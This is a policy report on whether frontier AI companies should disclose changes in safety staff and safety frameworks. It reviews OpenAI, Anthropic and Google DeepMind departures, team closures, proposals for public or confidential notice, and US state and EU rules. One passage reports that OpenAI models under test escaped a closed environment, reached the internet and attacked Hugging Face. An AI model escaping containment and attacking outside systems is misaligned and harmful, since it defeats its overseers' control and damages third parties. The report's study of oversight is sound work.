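# Should AI Companies Have to Disclose Changes in Their Safety Staff and Safety Processes?

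## The question and the background it needs

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Before a model goes on sale, safety staff at these companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could escape its developer's control. Many of the companies also publish policies that describe this testing. Safety staff join and leave, and companies rewrite their policies, sometimes without announcing it. The question is whether the law should require companies to disclose these changes.

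Suppose the head of a company's safety team resigns, and within a month the company closes the team and hands its work to three product groups. Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide whether the company must tell the public, a regulator, or nobody outside the company. The drafter also has to set a deadline, and the difference between four days and ninety matters when the next model may be weeks from release. Finally, the rule has to specify what the notice contains. A notice with only a name and a date is easy to prepare but gives the reader little information. One that also covers the reason for the change, the successor and who now advises on releases would be much more useful, but also much easier to get wrong or to fight over in court.

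### Frontier developers and their safety staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives a workable definition of the companies in question. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

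The work of safety staff is easiest to follow at OpenAI, whose job listings describe it in some detail. It starts with threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could come about and what a model would contribute to it. The role in *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* involves writing these for biological, cyber and other misuse and for loss of control, and checking with the people who run the tests that the tests cover the severe risks. Those tests, called capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something dangerous when testers push it to try. Other staff build safeguards, including the monitoring systems described in *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, which are meant to catch problems early. The person hired under *Head of Preparedness* runs all of this and has to make sure that the results "directly inform launch decisions".

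Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group informs the company's decisions by recommending what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Company leadership may then accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. How much influence the advice has depends a good deal on who gives it and whether the executives are used to listening, and readers can't check either from the framework.

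### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR, a research organisation that helped to invent these frameworks, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions under which they would halt a release, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development. All twelve discuss accountability and how they will update their policies.

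OpenAI's thresholds for biology show how a model's capabilities determine which safeguards it needs. A model reaches the "High" level if it could give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could fully engineer one without human intervention. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release it. People have to design the tests, judge whether the help was "meaningful" and decide which safeguards are adequate.

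Staffing is not one of METR's nine elements, although some frameworks mention it. Anthropic promised in its first policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the promise remained in the text through several revisions. More often, a framework describes a function without specifying who performs it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades the companies, found that the newest frameworks were fuller than earlier ones but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Outcomes depend more on the people applying a framework when its text is loose.

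### Three kinds of event

Discussion of "safety changes" at AI companies tends to run together three things that call for different treatment.

Departures of safety staff make headlines, but they are the hardest changes to interpret. People quit because a rival pays more, they are ill, they want to start a company, or they think their employer is about to do something dangerous, and an outsider can't tell which from the departure alone. A deputy may continue the work without interruption. The person who leaves also has a claim to keep their reasons private.

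A company can change its safety teams or reporting lines without anyone leaving. It can keep every safety researcher but spread them among product groups, where each reports to a manager with a launch date to meet. Depending on the company, this either weakens the safety work or brings it closer to the engineers who need it. People may even disagree about whether a team has closed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

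Outsiders are best placed to spot changes to a written policy, because they can compare the old text with the new. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, and Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the change, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it issued a substantially rewritten version, and it later explained in its public, dated change log that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4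 by July.

A company's safety staff and safety processes can change independently. Everyone who knows how to apply its safety framework can leave while the text stays the same, or the company can rewrite the framework without any change in staff. A disclosure rule that covers only the text will miss the departures. If the rule covers only staffing, it will miss the rewrite and also include many people who left just because they found better jobs.

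### Why outsiders might care

Economists speak of an information asymmetry when one side of an arrangement knows something that matters to the other side, and the other side cannot easily find it out. For example, a tenant can read the fire-safety notice in the lobby of her apartment block, but she cannot see whether the landlord still employs anyone to test the alarms. If that person leaves, the landlord knows at once, but the notice stays the same and the tenant may not find out until there is a fire.

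Readers of an AI company's safety framework, and the public at large, rely on promises that at most a few hundred people, all strangers to them, are in a position to keep. The public has no agreement with the company. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Most of the people who would suffer in such an incident do not work at the company, and many may never have used its products.

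Even the number of people working on AI safety is guesswork. The columnist Parmy Olson had to make her own rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), and concluded that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Governments also lack information that AI companies have. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes this deficit and contrasts it with aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of a new aircraft technology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for describing its governance structure to outsiders and 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies. OpenAI had written about consulting the government but had not specified what information it would share.

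Outsiders want to know whether the models are safe and whether the company is keeping its word. A resignation is at best indirect evidence of either, so the case for requiring notice of staff changes depends on direct evidence being scarce, late or under the company's control. Anyone who thinks better direct evidence is within reach will want to put political effort into getting that instead.

### Four positions

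No one appears to have published a proposal for a rule specifically about changes in safety staff, which is somewhat surprising given the number of other AI disclosure proposals in 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September a bipartisan group of senators announced a transparency bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a month later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* includes proposals on disclosing the goals a company trains into its models and its reasons for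 thinking the models safe. Perhaps the closest proposal to a staffing rule came from an AI developer, Anthropic, which suggested in 2025 that each covered company identify a corporate officer primarily responsible for carrying out its framework. If a law required companies to name this officer, a regulator could see when the officer left, but Anthropic did not propose requiring companies to give notice of the departure.

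The advocates of each position, then, are mostly people who have argued for something next door to it.

Public event disclosure would require a company to announce certain changes to everyone within a fixed number of days, much as American public companies report certain events to investors on Form 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this idea. It asks which AI risk events already matter enough to investors to warrant immediate disclosure, and cites with approval the view that companies should treat more things as material than they do now. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public should learn of new capabilities closer to the time the company notices them. After several exits from OpenAI, a writer in Lawfare argued that the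 departures were themselves an alarm bell, because people who take AI risk seriously had every reason to stay at the leading laboratory. A public rule would prevent any single official from withholding the information, but it could also alarm the public when someone has left for purely personal reasons.

Under confidential notice, companies would send the same information to a regulator without publishing it. Kolt and colleagues make the most developed case for this. Companies would report to government and share part of the material with independent experts and other reporting companies. One category of information covers review processes and other internal governance mechanisms, including circumstances in which these "were not effective or were not adopted". A disbanded review team would fit this category, although the paper does not mention one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose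 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise assigns some sensitive information to private summaries for regulators. Sixteen companies accepted the principle, at least on paper, at the Seoul summit in 2024. Their commitments, quoted by Belfield (2025) in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, promise public transparency with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and fuller disclosure to trusted actors such as home governments. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid, since a frank report to a regulator damages their reputation less than a frank press release. But it also relies entirely on the recipient to act on the information, and Kolt and colleagues concede that the bodies receiving reports may lack the capacity to analyse them or respond.

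Instead of disclosing single events, companies could report regularly on how many people work on safety, which posts are vacant, who reports to whom, and how often leadership overruled its advisers. No prominent advocate has asked for exactly this, but parts of it appear in existing proposals and rules. The paper on internal deployments proposes that developers report what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, a process measure that a regulator could track from quarter to quarter. As Kodama and Chen note, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to resource their risk management teams appropriately. That commitment would be hard to check without staffing figures. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and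 exempts those reports from public records requests, so periodic reports can be confidential too. Regular reports avoid singling out individuals and show trends, but they are slow. A company that closes a team the day after filing a quarterly report would not have to report the closure for almost three months.

The case for no new duty comes from two camps. Some founders and investors oppose new duties in general and would prefer the industry to police itself, as KQED reported from San Francisco's Tech Week in *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The other camp accepts heavy regulation but would aim it at the models. In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A coalition letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (2026)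 complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies keep their own commitments, and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's bargain, in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check the claims. Current and former employees of the laboratories have pressed for protected channels to boards, regulators and watchdog groups in an open letter covered by TIME. None of them has opposed a staff notice, but their proposals raise the question of what it would add if a regulator could test the model, audit the company and hear from worried employees.

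The main reply is that a notice that the testing team has gone could arrive before an incident report, an audit or a whistleblower's account. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, an audit describes the company as it stood when the auditors came, and a whistleblower has to be willing to take the risk. Earlier notice helps only if such changes tend to come before trouble and the person who reads the notice has the power to act on it.

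## How safety departures and reorganisations have become known

Outsiders have usually learned of changes in an AI company's safety staff from reporters or from the people leaving, sometimes within hours and sometimes several weeks later. Most known cases are from OpenAI, which has closed or reorganised several safety teams since 2024.

### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team was responsible for working out how to build AI smarter than people safely. Its two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. The post made headlines the same day, including *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). By then WIRED had reported that OpenAI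 had disbanded the team, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. So the public learned of the closure, and one leader's explanation of what was wrong, within days of the two men leaving. A bare notice of the closure would not have mentioned, for instance, that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it, which Fortune reported separately and Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, later recalled.

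Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), resigned that October after more than six years. In the post announcing his resignation, he also broke the news of his team's closure. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. One reason he gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish. Part of the team's work passed to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify what would happen to the other staff. His account was about as full as outsiders have had of any closure, but it also left open who would do much of the team's work.

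In September 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly announced that Joshua Achiam would lead Mission Alignment, a smaller team that would promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman made no comparable announcement when the team ended. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team "in recent weeks", moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. All seven still worked at OpenAI, so none of them had a departure to announce. OpenAI then confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, which reported them on 11 February (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

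### Three heads of Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff it was moving him to a research job, and Palazzolo made this public the following week in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all".

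His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had left the post three weeks earlier to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. He had spent years as a manager and wanted to build things again. When Obsolete asked about the move, a spokesperson disclosed that OpenAI had restructured its safety organisation, put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread preparedness work across several teams. The restructuring mattered more than his change of job, and it came out because a journalist had seen the LinkedIn post and asked about it.

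OpenAI filled the post again in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. Altman announced the appointment and wrote that he would "sleep better tonight", according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*. Scandinaro held the job for about six months at most. Nobody at OpenAI announced that he had left the job, and it became known in August only as a detail of a larger dispute.

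### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The dispute followed a reorganisation in July. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving, and WIRED reported it the same week, on Friday 10 July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

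Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Outsiders could not tell whether the safety teams would gain more from this role than they lost by reporting to a research executive.

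Later in July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior people in existing teams took over responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other areas. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its first public share sale. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended it as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", while one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among the staff.

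On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site TNW. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom these leaders reported. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

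The two accounts agree on nearly everything an outsider could check. Different senior people lead the work on different risks, they work within existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes his exit from the role as the only change to the team, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* reports his move to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

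It is still disputed whether the people doing this work make up a team. In the original article, Constantin took the Financial Times report to mean that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI says there is a team, and that Jain is the person with the whole picture. Someone with access could settle the matter quickly by asking whether the group has its own manager below Jain, whether it has its own staff and budget, and who combines the separate findings into one judgement before a release. Neither OpenAI nor the newspapers published the answers.

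OpenAI's past usage does not help clarify this. Its spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread over several teams in April 2025. Ten months later the company hired a new head of Preparedness, so it evidently did not regard spreading the work out as closing the team. A reader who learned in August 2026 that several teams now shared the work might reasonably have thought this was new, though something similar had been true for over a year.

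Meanwhile the word "disbanded" spread. Engadget's first version mentioned "staff cuts", apparently without basis, and the site later apologised for inaccurate information. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated two days before the denial, records that OpenAI "dissolved" the team. OpenAI could have prevented most of this by publishing a short, dated notice in July that listed who led each area and whom they reported to, without having to label the change.

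Agarwal's departure from OpenAI that July was less publicised but may have mattered as much. She had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentioned her exit near the end of an article on 14 August. The group rotates its chair yearly and the 2025 framework did not name its members, so the public could not tell whether she was still chair when she left. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also "quietly left" after less than a year, according to Fortune (2026), which credited the Financial Times with the news. Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, had gone by mid-August as well.

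### People who announced their own exits

Most of the known cases at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are resignations that the departing employee made public. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026, his last day. He warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril'*). He also wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and many commentators suspected that compromises on safety had driven him out. Global News reported that he also wanted to write and to take a degree in poetry. A regulator who received this letter would have struggled to decide what, if anything, to investigate.

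Alex Turner gave much more specific reasons. He resigned as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that in his view lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Turner's own essay of July 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recounts his attempts to stop the deal from inside the company. His complaint was about who would use the models and for what, which has little to do with whether Google tests them properly.

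Two researchers left within about a week of each other in late August to join METR, the evaluation organisation. Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, mentioned his move on X. On 11 September, two weeks after leaving, he gave his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report near-misses as well as incidents, and submit their safety frameworks to independent assessment. He did not ask them to give notice of staff changes.

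Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and explained why about three weeks later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 13 September, in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and thought the chance of AI doing enormous harm within five years was frighteningly high. English-language coverage followed, including Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned and warned that AI progress might be moving faster than research on how to control it, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

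The most widely noticed resignation of the year was that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on Anthropic's pre-training team, not on safety (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text. Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and his announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

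A disclosure rule limited to safety staff would not have covered Coxon, and neither would one limited to senior people, since he had been at Anthropic for four months. The rule would have to include ordinary researchers across the whole company, and a regulator would then receive many routine notices for each one worth reading.

A notice would probably also have added nothing. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would later come under pressure to cut corners (*Scoop*, 2026). His post warned about the whole industry and described no change in Anthropic's safety staff or procedures.

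Two people who stayed at Anthropic were arguably more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported their replies to a former colleague on social media. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. No staffing notice would contain statements like these, which became public because the two managers chose to reply.

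By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was much less famous than Coxon, but a rule about safety staff would suit his case far better, because outsiders learn most of what they know about OpenAI's testing from the reports he oversaw.

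### How long the public waited

The table lists the main cases in order. The fourth column gives the earliest public source that the coverage identifies.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment | May 2024 | By 17 May 2024 | WIRED | Unknown, probably days |
| OpenAI reassigns Mądry | July 2024 | The week after OpenAI told staff | Palazzolo | About a week |
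| OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | October 2024 | With Brundage's resignation | Brundage | None |
| Candela leaves Preparedness | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Candela, on LinkedIn | Three weeks |
| OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | By 11 February 2026 | Platformer | Some weeks |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | 9 February 2026 | 9 February 2026 | Sharma, on X | None |
| Heidecke tells staff he is leaving OpenAI | Week of 6 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | WIRED | Four days at most |
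| Turner leaves Google DeepMind | By July 2026 | July 2026 | Turner | Unknown |
| Agarwal leaves OpenAI | July 2026 | By 14 August 2026 | Axios, if nobody was earlier | Six weeks at most |
| Bakalar leaves OpenAI | Unknown | 10 August 2026 | Financial Times | Unknown |
| OpenAI disbands or rearranges Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | Financial Times | About two weeks |
| Engels leaves Google DeepMind | Late August 2026 | About 13 September 2026 | Engels, on X | Three weeks |
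| Benton leaves Anthropic | About 28 August 2026 | 11 September 2026 (his reasons) | Benton | Two weeks for the reasons, less for the fact |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Coxon, on X | None |
| Robinson leaves OpenAI | By early October 2026 | Early October 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |

As far as the coverage shows, the company was not the first to tell the public in any of these fifteen cases. OpenAI usually confirmed the facts after a reporter had found them, and it tended to describe the change as bringing safety work closer to the rest of the company. It was more willing to publicise appointments. Altman personally announced the leaders of Mission Alignment and Preparedness when they started, but the public learned from journalists that both had left those roles.

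Eight of the cases have dates precise enough to estimate the delay. This excludes Benton's, because he announced the move before he explained it. Three became public at once. Heidecke's took a few days, Mądry's about a week, the Preparedness change about two weeks, and Candela's and Engels's three weeks each. The median is between four and seven days. A deadline of four business days, like the usual one for Form 8-K, would have sped up only the slowest four, by a few days to about two weeks. That is a modest gain, though two weeks can matter if a company is about to release a model.

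Except in Engels's case, the long delays involve people who changed jobs within the company: Mądry, Candela, Scandinaro and the seven members of Mission Alignment. Most of them said nothing in public at the time. People who resign in protest tend to announce it quickly themselves. A rule that covered only departures would therefore mostly require companies to disclose what the public already learns within days, and it would miss the reassignments that have taken longest to become known.

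These delays also make the present arrangement look better than it is, because the median excludes changes that never became public.

### Missing cases and one-sided reasons

Most departures from OpenAI's safety staff may have gone unnoticed. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the company had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had 16. That is a net loss of about 14 people, several times the number whose exits had made the news by then. Fortune (2024) published the estimate with a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems. The estimate came from one critic, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

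A list of departures doesn't show who was hired. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, while John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, had moved to Anthropic in August 2024. A company could appear in the table five times and still employ more safety researchers than before. An outsider would need headcounts at regular intervals to know whether its safety staff had shrunk, and none of these cases produced them.

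The table has no entries for Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, but that doesn't show that their safety staff have stayed. The cases in the table became public because someone inside talked to a reporter or had a large following on X, and employees at some companies are much more willing than others to share such information. OpenAI probably has the most entries partly because many journalists cover it closely. Dismissals are another gap in the table, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026.

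Explanations for departures come almost entirely from the people who left. They decide what to mention, and some have money at stake. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have owned them, which makes him more credible about Anthropic, but he still held shares in its rival OpenAI. Companies have their own motives for saying little about a named former employee, and accounts from inside are often anonymous. One unnamed source told Axios that people saw OpenAI's executive departures that summer as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. That may be true of the sales executives who made up much of the list, but it doesn't explain why Agarwal or Heidecke left.

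Even someone who leaves and describes everything they saw may be unable to tell the public whether the company was keeping its commitments. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures there were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

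## What AI laws already require when safety staff or policies change

California now requires large frontier developers to publish their safety promises and keep them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from January 2027, and several leading companies have signed a European Union (EU) code of practice. Under all three laws and the code, a company has to disclose important changes to its written safety policy. None requires it to tell anyone that the head of a safety team has left or that the team has closed. A few provisions concern staffing indirectly, and New York has created an office that could probably ask for more disclosure without a new law.

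### Changes to a written policy

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law's text at AGORA. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same rule in almost the same words.

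The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, but its framework duties start only in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another firm, describes an emerging patchwork. The first view is closer to the truth on framework changes, since a company can satisfy all three states by publishing one document within 30 days. The laws differ more in what they let a regulator find out about the company's organisation.

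None of the three defines "material modification", a gap that DLA Piper (2025) pointed out soon after California passed its law. The company therefore initially decides whether a change is big enough to publish. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to consider releasing "critical risk" models would surely have qualified if SB 53 had been in force. It is harder to tell whether a new paragraph on who advises the executives before a launch would qualify, and that is the kind of change that matters most for this report.

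The 30 days also start when the company changes its framework, so it can rewrite the framework on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and publish the rewrite on the thirtieth. But with each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework, and a careful reader might notice the change. A lawyer could argue that the company must follow the old framework until it publishes the new one, but the text of SB 53 doesn't settle this.

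California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a company's yearly revenue. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that wanted to hide a change could afford these penalties, so the laws depend on companies not wanting to be caught breaking them.

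The EU's deadline is much shorter. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI promise to give the European AI Office, the regulator for these models, the full text of each update to their framework within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The public may get only a summary, and only where the Code considers publication necessary.

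OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter and Meta has not, according to Kodama and Chen. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the AI Act, the law that the Code elaborates. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

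A signatory that operates in California must therefore send the AI Office an updated framework within about a week and publish a justification within 30 days. For written policies, a new disclosure rule would mostly have to fill in details, such as which changes count as material.

### Provisions that touch on staffing

SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework the "internal governance practices" it uses to carry the framework out, and to comply with the framework, so some staffing changes are legally significant. For example, a company might promise in its framework that a particular officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, will review every risk assessment. If the officer leaves and nobody takes over, the company will soon violate its framework, and California can fine it. If the company instead removes the post from the framework, it has arguably made a material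 modification and has to publish a justification.

This protects the post, but the company could replace an experienced and stubborn officer with a compliant one without having to disclose the change. It also rewards vagueness, because a company whose framework promises only "appropriate senior review" can rearrange its staff as it likes, while one that commits to a particular team or officer takes on legal risk each time it reorganises. New York's version may help a little, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Kodama and Chen also read the New York law as demanding more detailed frameworks.

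SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's Preparedness team. A company that tells reporters it has not disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks is arguably making a statement about how it manages those risks, so the attorney general would have grounds to check it. But a company can avoid the rule by saying nothing, as OpenAI did for the first two weeks or so.

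Illinois comes closest to a requirement about safety staff. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties. A thorough auditor would ask who runs the safety work, whether that person can delay a launch, and whether anyone has overruled them. The answers would be more useful than a notice that someone had left. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

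Audits can be slow to reveal changes. If a company closed its testing team the day after an auditor finished, the public might wait more than a year to read about it in the next report, while the press has usually found such changes within weeks. The auditor's access could also be too limited. The Illinois text entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention interviews with staff, and documents alone rarely show whether a manager has real authority. To protect trade secrets or security, the company is also allowed to forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents.

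The EU Code has more requirements than the American laws for how companies organise their safety work. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have to keep risk managers independent and let staff challenge decisions about risk. The Code also calls for clear responsibility for risk at every level of the company, and the framework has to describe how that responsibility is allocated. A signatory that moves responsibility from one part of the company to another may therefore have to update its framework and send the AI Office the new version.

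The Code bears directly on OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also oversees research. Under the Code, a company counts as having allocated responsibilities properly if, among other conditions, at least one senior executive supports and monitors risk management without also being responsible for research or product development. A company can satisfy the Code in other ways, so combining the two jobs is not automatically a breach, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the change.

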